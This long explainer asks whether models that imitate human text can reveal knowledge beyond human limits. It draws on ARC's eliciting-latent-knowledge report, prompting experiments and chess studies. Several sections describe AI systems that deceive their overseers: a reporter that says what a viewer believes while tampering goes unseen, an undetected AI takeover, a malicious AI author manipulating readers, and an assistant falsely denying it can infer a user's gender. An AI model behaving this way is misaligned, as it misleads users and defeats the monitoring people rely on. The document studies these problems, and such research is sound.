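Even so, the character's words are misleading about the model. Evans and colleagues note that a model trained on human text learns to write "I don't know" where people would, and people lack different information than the model does. They also cite a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-3's confidence and its accuracy on a range of standardized tests, so GPT-3 had some information about its own reliability. But imitation doesn't specifically train a model to express that confidence in words.

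An honest character can also know things that the model does not. When Evans and colleagues, who were in Oxford, asked GPT-3 for the closest supermarket, it gave directions to the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. People who answer this question usually know the neighbourhood, so a confident answer is the probable continuation, even though the model had no information about where the question came from.

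*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* makes the same point about any system trained to copy human demonstrations. The demonstrator may know more or less than the system, so the copied behaviour will be overconfident in some places and underconfident in others. For example, people rarely need to ask about common sense, so a model that copies how often they ask will ask too rarely if its common sense is worse than theirs.

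Current assistants sometimes withhold information in a similar way. *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* gives the example of a model that has read enough of a user's writing to infer the user's gender much better than chance. When asked directly, it replies that it has no access to personal information. A limit to what a human would know probably doesn't explain this reply, since a perceptive reader could make the same guess. Developers may well have trained the assistant to give it.

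Wrong answers are worse than refusals, especially when experts make the same mistake. If their mistakes differ, a model that imitates them will spread its probability over several answers, so a user who asks the same question ten times will get different replies and have reason to be suspicious. The most common reply may even be right, if more experts choose the right answer than any single wrong one.

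If nearly all experts hold the same false belief, all ten replies will agree. They will also sound confident, because the experts are confident. Belief in the aether was such an error in the 1880s.

The usual ways of checking an answer also fail to catch an error that experts share. A second expert or another model trained on the same literature will confirm the mistake. If the question appears in a benchmark, experts will have written the answer key, so a model that gives the true answer will be marked wrong.

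## Is this the same as the "human simulator" failure?

When experts share an error, asking more experts won't reveal it. It would help if the model could report what it knows, and getting it to do so is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks.

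In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that an AI system trained to answer questions might learn to say what a person would believe instead of what the system knows. They called such a system a human simulator. A base model writing as an honest person seems to fit this description.

### The vault and its reporter

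Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and mechanical defences that no person knows how to operate them all, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could perform, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

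Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone. A sequence may look good because it keeps the diamond safe, or because it leaves a fake on the pedestal or disables the camera. More cameras would stop some of these tricks, but Christiano and colleagues thought it dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

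If the predictor correctly predicts what a disabled camera will show, it must be using information about the tampering, which is latent knowledge in the sense defined earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow every action and spot any tampering. People would label these cases, and the developers would hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way for the reporter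 to answer may be to put that into words.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

A reporter that does this is a direct translator. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and names the place that contains them.

A human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

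Let $o$ be everything the labeller sees, $h(o)$ the labeller's answer, and $s$ the predictor's internal state. The direct translator answers $t(s)$ for some function $t$, and the human simulator answers $h(o)$. The training loss measures how far a reporter's answers are from the labels. The labels are also $h(o)$, so the human simulator always matches them. The direct translator matches them whenever the labeller and the predictor are both right. If people label 10,000 cases without a mistake and the predictor is also right about all of them, both reporters get a perfect score, and the labels don't favor either one.

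Now suppose that in one case a thief swapped the diamond for a piece of glass and the labeller didn't notice. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, so it matches 9,999 labels. The human simulator repeats the labeller's mistake and matches all 10,000. Scott Alexander made the same point about language models on Astral Codex Ten. After one wrong label, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

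Christiano and colleagues think that developers could cope with a few mistakes if something else in the training favoured the direct translator. If 10,000 examples were enough to train it, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Developers could also check or discard labels that have an unusually large influence on the result. The tie between the direct translator and the human simulator is a harder problem, because it remains even when every label is right.

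The tie doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected any training strategy for which someone could describe a plausible case of failure, however unlikely. The persona argument has a stronger conclusion. If its four premises hold, the persona's answers will be limited to what humans know.

### The photograph over the camera

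In Alexander's retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Suppose the thief does this between two frames, so that no viewer could notice, and the predictor has inferred from the actions that it will happen.

The same case can arise with a prompt. A user gives a base model a description of the footage and the vault's log of actions, which is too complicated for a person to follow. The prompt says that an honest guard with twenty years' experience has watched the footage, and that his employer asks him whether the diamond is safe. Suppose the model can tell from the log that someone covered the lens, and uses this to predict later entries. It has latent knowledge of the theft, but the guard has seen a diamond on a pedestal, so the model has him answer that it is safe.

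| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Prompted guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief covers the lens and takes it | Diamond | Gone | Safe | Safe |

People can label the undisturbed diamond and the open theft correctly, and all three columns match in both cases. When the lens is covered, the direct translator's answer differs from the other two. A viewer would label that case "safe", the kind of mistake that favours the human simulator.

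The footage of the covered lens is identical to the footage of a safe diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses such a pair of cases to show that a human simulator must give the same answer to both, because nothing it uses differs between them. The same is true of the guard. Making him more cautious wouldn't help much. He might add that he can't rule out tampering, but he would add this when the diamond is safe too.

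In both failures, the model gives the answer a person would reach from limited evidence, regardless of what else the model knows.

### An accident and a request

The developers of the vault want a direct translator, and a human simulator would be an accident of training. A user who prompts for an honest guard, however, has asked for a simulated human. Training might still make the reporter a direct translator, but a successful human persona can't be one, because a model that mentioned the photograph would not be faithfully portraying a guard who had only watched the recording.

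A persona is easier to replace than a human simulator. Once training has produced a human simulator, it will answer every question as a human would until developers retrain it. A persona depends on the prompt, so a new prompt can introduce a different speaker without any change to the model.

The two also differ in what determines the imagined person's evidence. The human simulator imitates the labeller, so the labelling procedure determines what the imagined person sees and understands. Developers would have to collect new labels and retrain the model to change that. With a persona, the prompt determines the evidence, so a user can change it in a few words, for example by saying that the guard is in the vault instead of the control room.

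To fix the reporter, developers need either training cases that a human simulator gets wrong or a training rule that selects the direct translator when both score equally well. Neither would help with the guard, because the model has interpreted the request correctly. The user has to stop asking for a person who has seen only the recording.

Even a perfect solution to ARC's problem would leave some superhuman knowledge unsaid. ARC deliberately limits itself to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. ARC doesn't require the reporter to explain viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, the reporter could just say that miasma was present, since the overseers use that word for whatever makes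 people fall ill together. The human ceiling would keep a persona from revealing either the missing diamond or the viruses, while ARC's problem covers only the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues did see a connection with language models, which they thought might become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. It would then become less and less clear whether a model is explaining its own beliefs or predicting what a human would say. They also noted that a predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse. They didn't concentrate on this case, because a reporter could also learn to simulate people from scratch. But a base model has learned to predict human writing, so a reporter attached to one could probably learn to simulate people easily.

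### Letting the thief write the labels

One remedy ARC proposes is to include cases in which the footage fools people but the labels are right. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to deceive the people watching. If she covers the lens and removes the diamond, she labels the case "gone", though every viewer would label it "safe". A reporter that simulates a viewer now gets the case wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

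Christiano and colleagues illustrate the operator's advantage by supposing that the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan on number 9. A viewer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera.

Their counterexample is a reporter that simulates a better viewer, one who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter catches weakness 9, so it matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. But it reasons only with human concepts. If the AI later corrupts the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors that no person knows, the simulated viewer finds nothing wrong and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. The operator could not have prepared the reporter for this attack, because she doesn't know the physics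 either.

A fairly close counterpart in prompting is to ask for a speaker with better evidence, such as the thief, whose honest confession would mention the photograph. But a prompt for a thief's confession implies that there was a theft. The model would probably write a similar confession if the diamond were still on its pedestal, so the confession would be no evidence that anyone had taken it.

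A second guard who has just walked into the vault is a better choice, because his presence doesn't imply that anything is wrong. If the model connects its information about the theft with what this guard would see, he will report an empty pedestal, even after the transistor attack, which only fools people who rely on the camera. In this case, a different human speaker is enough to elicit the model's knowledge.

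He would still fail to spot a good glass copy. *ELK Proposal* failed for a similar reason. It described a design in which the predictor must do part of its thinking inside a simulated human mind. This was meant to make the predictor translate what it knows into human concepts to get useful thinking in return. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the work on conditioning discussed earlier, pointed out that the system could instead show the simulated human what additional, imaginary cameras would record. These pictures would be accurate in training, but a later attack might fool the imaginary cameras too. The proposal's author accepted the counterexample and thought it 90 per cent likely that every simple design has one.

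The second guard is in effect another imaginary camera. A user who suspects the gem is a glass copy can replace the guard with a gem expert who runs tests. Each new speaker has better evidence than the last but is still limited to what a person could detect, so none would notice a copy that passes every test people know how to perform. The user also has to guess what kind of deception to look for, although the model may already have that information.

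### Penalties and prizes

Other remedies keep the same labels and try to make the human simulator harder to learn. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of fundamental physics, even "How many people are in the room?" could require a long translation. The model of a person stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the human simulator.

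The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other ideas in early 2022. It reports receiving 197 proposals and awarding 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal dealt with the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, not that it had solved the problem. ARC published further counterexamples to the winning ideas.

One winning idea, from Sam Marks, uses a series of attempted thefts. In each, the thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between frames. A direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Training could penalize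 such jumps.

ARC objected that a small change in the predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then also change sharply, perhaps more than the human simulator's.

Prompting has no counterpart to these penalties because a prompt doesn't change what the model has learned. A user could still ask the prompted guard about Marks's ten attempts and watch for a sudden change in its answers. The guard would report nine thefts and then a safe diamond. This would be good evidence that the model was simulating a person, which is what the prompt asked it to do.

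### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC's report was optimistic about progress. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 per cent chance of a major advance within a year. The problem proved hard to turn into experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says the problem made philosophical sense but describes having trouble thinking of concrete tests to run on current models.

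The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on mechanistic estimation, which means predicting how a neural network will behave by analysing its computations instead of running it on many examples. The part of this programme closest to the photograph case is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would determine whether an output looks good for the right reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, reports that work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold. Nobody has yet stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't say how it would work. He also thinks ARC has neglected the difference between making the world good and making a user think it is good.

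In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was leading ARC again. He gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. In the discussion below the post, he describes a possible success, in which an estimator built from an explanation of a model gives the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take control.

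Christiano acknowledges an exception for a takeover that people would not notice even if they investigated. This is the same problem as the photograph over the lens, with the investigators in place of the guard. He thinks dealing with it will require a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just to the observations. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects that finding explanations at all will be the main obstacle.

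## Can the prompt describe a speaker who knows more than any human?

The guards and gem experts a user could send into the vault were all people, so they were limited to what people can detect. The user could instead dispute the premise that the prompt must describe a human speaker, and describe a genius, an all-knowing oracle, an expert writing in 2050 or a superintelligent AI.

A prompt can describe a speaker who is never wrong, but the description is only text, and the model still has to work out what kind of document would contain it. The approach is sensible to try because predicting such a speaker requires the model to estimate the true answer. Its probability that the speaker gives a certain answer would then be its own probability that the answer is true, so the speaker's ignorance would no longer limit the model's answers.

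### A woman with an IQ of 9,000

Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) begins with a prompt in which Bob questions Alice, a smart and honest assistant sitting in an Oxford library with access to an online encyclopaedia. The prompt usually helps because the description makes the model put more weight on reliable speakers.

Nardo had seen users go much further by describing a character called Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000, an unlimited computer and perfect honesty. Nardo argues that this makes the answers worse. A truthful narrator would hardly describe a real woman this way, so the description is strong evidence that the text is fiction, and in bad fiction clever characters make stupid mistakes for the sake of the plot. Jane is less likely than Alice to give a correct blueprint for a gadget, even though she is more likely to invent one.

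The user might add that the story is "100% true". Nardo replies with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's line that there is no outside-text. Readers can usually trust a printed book's preface to describe the book. In a prompt, however, the promise is part of the same text that describes Jane, and storytellers make such promises too. If Jane is unbelievable, that makes the promise less credible as well.

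The mixture formula shows how much this could matter. These figures are invented:

| Prompt | Possible source | Weight | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | Fiction | 98% | 20% |
| Jane | Parody | 1.99% | 10% |
| Jane | A real oracle | 0.01% | 99% |
| A credible professor | A real professor | 90% | 60% |
| A credible professor | Fiction | 10% | 20% |

The model's accuracy as Jane is

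0.98 × 0.20 + 0.0199 × 0.10 + 0.0001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.20,

and as the professor it is

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.56.

The oracle is right almost every time but has so little weight that it adds only about one right answer in 10,000. For Jane to match the professor, the oracle's weight would have to rise from 0.01 per cent to about 46 per cent. To raise it that far, the user would need to add text that is more than 8,000 times as probable in an oracle's document as in fiction or parody.

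The professor's accuracy can't exceed 60 per cent, however believable the user makes the prompt. A bolder description allows for a more knowledgeable speaker but usually makes that speaker less probable. Nardo doesn't report measurements of Jane's accuracy, so it is unclear which description would make a real model most accurate.

A user could try to supply the missing evidence. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a prompt that begins "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious book or an April Fools' joke. They suggest adding observations that would be unlikely if it were a joke, such as the same page seen on several days, technical reviews, reports in reliable newspapers and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers.

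This should work fairly well for a book that people could have written. For an oracle, the user would have to invent the reviews and signatures, and some evidence is easy to check but very hard to invent. Hubinger and colleagues mention RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An oracle could state its factors, and anyone could check them by multiplying, but the user can't put them in the prompt. The user can leave such evidence out and let the model fill the gap, but the omission may lead the model to treat the prompt as fake.

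If the observations are improbable enough, the model may treat the text as a prompt. It might then predict what a user would write next in that prompt. Hubinger and colleagues think it quite plausible that a model would instead learn to predict what would follow if the observations were real. Even then, the observations would show only that people had endorsed a book, not that the book was right.

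Naming a believable source is a more modest approach. GPT-3.5 replied evasively to the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". When Hubinger and colleagues put "ARC Technical Report" before it, the model began a report that claimed to present a full solution. They point out that this elicits an article claiming success, which may or may not be the model's best attempt at solving the problem.

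Jane's "perfect honesty" could be a problem too. Nardo conjectures that describing a virtuous character in detail makes the character's opposite easier to bring out, because stories pair heroes with villains and people write rules where others break them. A comment on the essay gives a counterexample. Suppose Jane is equally likely to be honest or a liar, and a liar would answer honestly half the time. Each honest answer then doubles the odds that she is honest, so after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to 1. But if a liar would always answer honestly until the plot twist, those ten answers don't change the odds.

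### Asking for a score nobody has reached

Researchers have tried something similar with games and simulated robots, where they can measure success exactly. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from recordings of earlier play instead of by playing. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trains a model to predict each recorded move from the recent history and the score the player went on to earn from that point. To get good play, a user enters a high target score and carries out the move the model predicts. After each move, the user subtracts the points just earned from the target.

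Asking the model for a high score is close to describing a very competent speaker and asking what they would say. The scores the model achieved were highly correlated with the scores the researchers asked for. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the model beat the best recorded score when asked for a higher one. Conditioning on success can therefore sometimes produce better performance than any example in the data.

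It isn't reliable, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when the target is far above the recorded scores, the model has to extrapolate, and the training objective doesn't constrain what it does there. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) applies the method to conversation and notes that, in theory, the data must already contain high-scoring examples from the same starting point.

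Combining partial successes can also be difficult. Suppose one player is excellent in the first half of a game and another in the second. A learner could in principle copy each player's better half and beat both. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) constructs a game with no randomness in which a decision transformer isn't guaranteed to play optimally, even though its training recordings contain every possible move in every situation. The proof assumes that the model responds to an unfamiliar history by mixing the moves from familiar ones.

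When chance affects the score, asking a model for a very high score can select for luck instead of skill. Suppose a safe move always earns 60 points, and a gamble earns 100 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Every recording with 100 points contains the gamble, so a model asked for 100 will gamble and earn 30 points on average instead of the safe 60. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), such failures come from a mismatch between the definition of success and the real goal. When the two match, imitating successful examples gives a cautious improvement, which can be very small if the move chosen has little effect on the outcome.

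Text has the same problem with luck. An investor described as having multiplied his money a hundredfold probably took large risks and got lucky, so his next recommendation may be poor. Labels in text are also less trustworthy than game scores, because a game program computes the score from what happened, while an author can write that Jane has an IQ of 9,000 without making her answers any better.

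### An expert writing in 2050

An expert in 2050 is much more plausible than Jane. They will presumably know many things that nobody knows now, possibly including some that a model has already worked out. If the model predicted this person's writing well, its answers would be limited to what people can know in 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who asks for a post that will appear in 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The model could predict how research will develop and what people will write by then. It could also predict a present-day text that claims to come from 2050. The second interpretation fits the training data better, because every document dated 2050 in today's corpora is fiction, speculation or a mistake. Under that interpretation, the model produces a present-day author's idea of 2050, which is still limited to human knowledge.

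Their informal tests of GPT-3.5 suggested that it mostly did this. It tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a future date. They also gave one version, text-davinci-002, newspaper excerpts with different dates and asked whether each was authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date.

The pattern was inconsistent. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when the date was 2100. It also accepted an article about success in the American midterm elections when it was dated to a year without midterms, and one about snow in New York dated July. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly concluded that GPT-3.5 treats text from the future as fiction. They had earlier cited a future date as an example of a prompt that improved the model's answers, but removed the example because these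 tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real.

They propose two changes to training:

- **Dates and sources:** Developers would mark every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then enter a future date in the same format, together with the address of a reliable site.
- **Training in order of time:** The model would see documents in the order they appeared, so that it always had to predict later text from earlier text. A request about next month would then resemble the tasks it had learned from.

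Neither change guarantees a good forecast of 2050. The model may treat a future date as an error or a trick, so Hubinger and colleagues want developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training. Training in chronological order mostly gives the model practice at predicting over very short gaps, or else gives it very few examples of longer ones. A model that predicts the next month well may not be able to predict the next 25 years.

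Later researchers tested prompts about the future with events whose outcomes they knew. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data then ended in September 2021. They asked the models either to predict events in 2022 directly or to write a story, set after the events, in which a character recounts them. They ran each prompt 100 times.

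For the 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompts often did worse than random guessing. In its stories, GPT-4 named Will Smith as Best Actor every time and Jessica Chastain as Best Actress 42 per cent of the time, but got Best Picture wrong. Neither kind of prompt produced winning lottery numbers or the basketball teams in the 2022 college semi-finals, which is some evidence that the models weren't looking up the answers.

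Pham and Cunningham also had GPT-4 write a speech in which Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, lists the past year's inflation figures. On average, his figures were closer to what consumers had expected in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. This is consistent with the model reproducing people's expectations, though it may have lacked more accurate information. Adding Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the prompt made his figures less accurate. GPT-4 refused to give the economic figures when asked directly, so the story may have helped here mainly by avoiding a refusal.

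A larger test with newer models found that asking for forecasts in the form of a story usually made them less accurate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with summaries of news from before each question opened. One prompt told the model it was an expert forecaster and asked for a probability. The other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question.

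Lu scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 with the direct prompt and 0.199 with the script. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script, and the exception, a large Qwen model, improved by only 0.005. On a separate set of 130 questions, ten models did worse with the script.

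Lu had to insist that the two forecasters, Silver and Tetlock, were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scripts in which the pair admitted getting the prediction wrong. Real forecasters do make mistakes, so even a speaker from the right date may not help. All 12 models were assistants, so the test is only indirect evidence about base models, but it doesn't support the idea that a later date brings out better knowledge.

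Even a sincere forecast is limited to what the model can predict. Training a model only on old text lets researchers compare its answers about the future with what happened. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. An author in 1930 might have written the same, so we can't tell from these answers whether the model is trying to forecast or imitating such an author.

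The probabilities that such models assign to descriptions of later events are more informative. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes the finding that these probabilities fall for events after talkie's training data ends, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then level off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar drop around the end of each historical model's training data. New vocabulary may explain some of the drop. Still, models of this size seem to lack detailed knowledge of the decades after their training data ends, and no prompt could bring out knowledge they don't have.

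Larger models may do better, but size alone probably isn't enough. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, cites research by Lazaridou and colleagues in which models did worse on text from after their training period, and scale alone didn't fix this. It also cites work by Dhingra and colleagues on models that take a date as an input, so that a user can ask what was true at a particular time. That is encouraging for labelling documents with dates, but a model has no documents from 2050 to learn that year's facts from, as it does for 2015.

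### A superintelligent AI as the speaker

A prompt can remove the limit of human knowledge more directly by describing the speaker as an AI. An AI could plausibly know things no person knows, and text by real AI systems is now common, so the model doesn't have to treat the prompt as fiction.

A model may infer an AI author even when the user hasn't asked for one. Hubinger and colleagues compare prompts for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. The 1990 game would most probably have come from exceptional human players, but a strong enough game in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI systems improve in other fields, requests for outstanding work there will also increasingly suggest an AI author.

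In one small example of this, GPT-3.5 wrote an ordinary article about the future of AI and then added that "an AI writer" had written it. When asked for the author at the start of the article, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence about base models, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 further to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

A user whose prompt produces an AI speaker doesn't know what that AI wants. A person who publishes a full solution to the alignment problem probably hopes that it works, but an AI might publish one to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues worry that if the model rates such an AI as the most probable author, it will write what that AI would write. They compare this to a researcher who does his best to say exactly what a malicious superintelligence would say. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice,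 even though he is human.

Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on how improbable the requested text is. Suppose that a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a malicious superintelligence already existing, and that such an AI would certainly produce the text. If people would otherwise produce it with a probability of 1 in 10, seeing the text raises the probability of an AI author only to about 1 per cent. If people would produce it with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the probability of an AI author rises to about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, and it is a strong assumption that the AI would certainly produce the text. Hubinger and colleagues justify this assumption by supposing that the AI knows what observations users will ask for and can arrange them.

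Asking for an honest AI is no more reliable than asking for an honest Jane. The user could instead describe a world in which AI systems are more likely to be trustworthy, for example because every major laboratory has adopted a particular safety method and announced that it works. The announcement will raise the probability the model assigns to the method working, unless that probability is already zero. In that case, the model will infer that the laboratories are mistaken or that someone has deceived them.

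The author's aims matter less for some answers, such as formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. But as Hubinger and colleagues point out, people don't know how to do this for most of what they would want from a powerful AI. A dishonest speaker could also do the most harm with facts that nobody can check. An honest person can't supply such facts, and a user has no good reason to believe an AI speaker who does.

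### Groups of people working for years

For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues prefer to keep the speaker human and have the prompt describe better conditions for people to work in. They think careful prompts could safely bring out what any conceivable person or group of people could produce, which is well above what an average person would. The limit is about safety, because a model asked for something beyond any human society might still answer, but it would almost certainly predict an AI author.

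A prompt that describes a large group could elicit much more of a model's knowledge than one that describes a single expert, because a group can gather evidence that an individual doesn't have. A physician reading one patient's file may estimate the risk of kidney disease less accurately than the model, but a team that has followed 100,000 patients for ten years could plausibly give an estimate as accurate as the model's.

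The limit is higher still if the prompt describes people who have had more time to learn. Darwin couldn't have described DNA in 1882, but other people had worked out its structure by 1953. A prompt for what a research community would know after seventy years of work would allow for that discovery, although a prompt for any one naturalist of 1882 would not. There is no obvious point at which people would stop learning, so what "any human society" could know might in principle include a great deal that is superhuman today.

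Making a model predict such a group is harder. If the group's seventy years begin now, its report comes from the future, with all the problems of a prompt dated 2050. If they began in the past, the model's training data contains a large amount of text that doesn't mention the project or its results. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a model might then conclude that the report is fiction or that someone has tampered with the past.

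During a long project, people may also build more capable AI systems, which then become the most likely source of the project's results. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing events that would slow this down, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. They even consider a nuclear war that enough researchers survive to continue their work. But such events cannot make the probability that an AI wrote the results lower than the probability the model assigns to a powerful AI already existing in secret.

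A user could also divide a large problem among many short projects, each small enough to be believable as human work. The projects have to run in parallel. If the user feeds the results of one into the next, the prompt shows a year's research appearing overnight, which again suggests an AI. This approach therefore helps little with work that has to be done in sequence. Running more projects also raises the risk that at least one contains a deceptive AI's work. If each project has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it, the risk across 1,000 projects is 63 per cent.

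Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for more than the model can do, since that makes an AI author more probable without improving the answer. A user could try less and less probable prompts and stop when the results stop improving, but this requires a way to measure the results. Doctors can check estimates of kidney disease by testing the patients later. When nobody can check a claim, the user can't tell whether a less probable prompt has drawn out more of the model's knowledge or only produced a more confident speaker.

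## Can a model that imitates people do better than the people it imitates?

A user can also leave the speaker as an ordinary person and try to get better answers than that person would give. Sampled answers are, on average, exactly as accurate as the imitated speakers' answers, but only if the model imitates them perfectly and the user samples in proportion to the answers' probabilities. If the user takes the most probable answer instead, the result resembles a vote among many speakers, which removes mistakes that only a few of them make. A model that imitates imperfectly may also let a character use information the character couldn't have, which researchers call leakage.

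### Chess models that outplayed their training data

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test the effect of voting. They trained small language models, called ChessFormer, on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, and learned to predict the next character of the record. The models did not receive the rules of chess, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

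To rate a model, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its most probable continuation, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. That is a large gain for the weaker one, since a player rated 1,500 can expect about 95 per cent of the points against a player rated 1,000. The two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1,500 never did.

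A small example shows why a low temperature can help. Suppose two weak players face the same position. One finds the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses her queen. The other also finds it 40 per cent of the time but otherwise loses a rook. A perfect imitation of the pair gives the right move a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder 30 per cent. Setting the temperature to $\tau$ usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

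$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right move rises to 47 per cent. At 0.1 it is 90 per cent, and close to zero the model plays the right move almost every time. This happens because both players blunder more often than not but make different blunders, so the right move is more likely than any other single move.

Zhang and colleagues compare the model with the best single expert, averaging performance over all questions. They prove that the model beats that expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer beats that expert. The proof makes the same assumptions as their result on sampled answers.

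They give two cases in which the most probable answer is better. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, like a player who makes mistakes under time pressure. These mistakes are spread over all the possible answers, so the best answer is still the most probable, and an imitation that always gives the most probable answer avoids the mistakes.

In the other case, several experts answer perfectly in their own fields and guess elsewhere. Suppose a physician and a lawyer take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, half of it medical and half legal. Each gets 100 per cent right in their own field and 25 per cent in the other's, or 62.5 per cent overall. On every question, averaging their answer probabilities gives 62.5 per cent for the right option and 12.5 per cent for each wrong one. Sampling from this average scores 62.5 per cent, but always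 choosing the most probable option scores 100 per cent.

The vote between physician and lawyer adds only breadth, because the physician already gets every medical question right. Removing random slips is more relevant to the human ceiling, because the imitation then does better than the expert on the same questions, although an expert who slips only at random already knows the answers.

The chess model seems to have improved by making fewer slips. Lowering the temperature of the model capped at 1,000 from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. Avoiding a few bad blunders probably accounts for much of the improvement.

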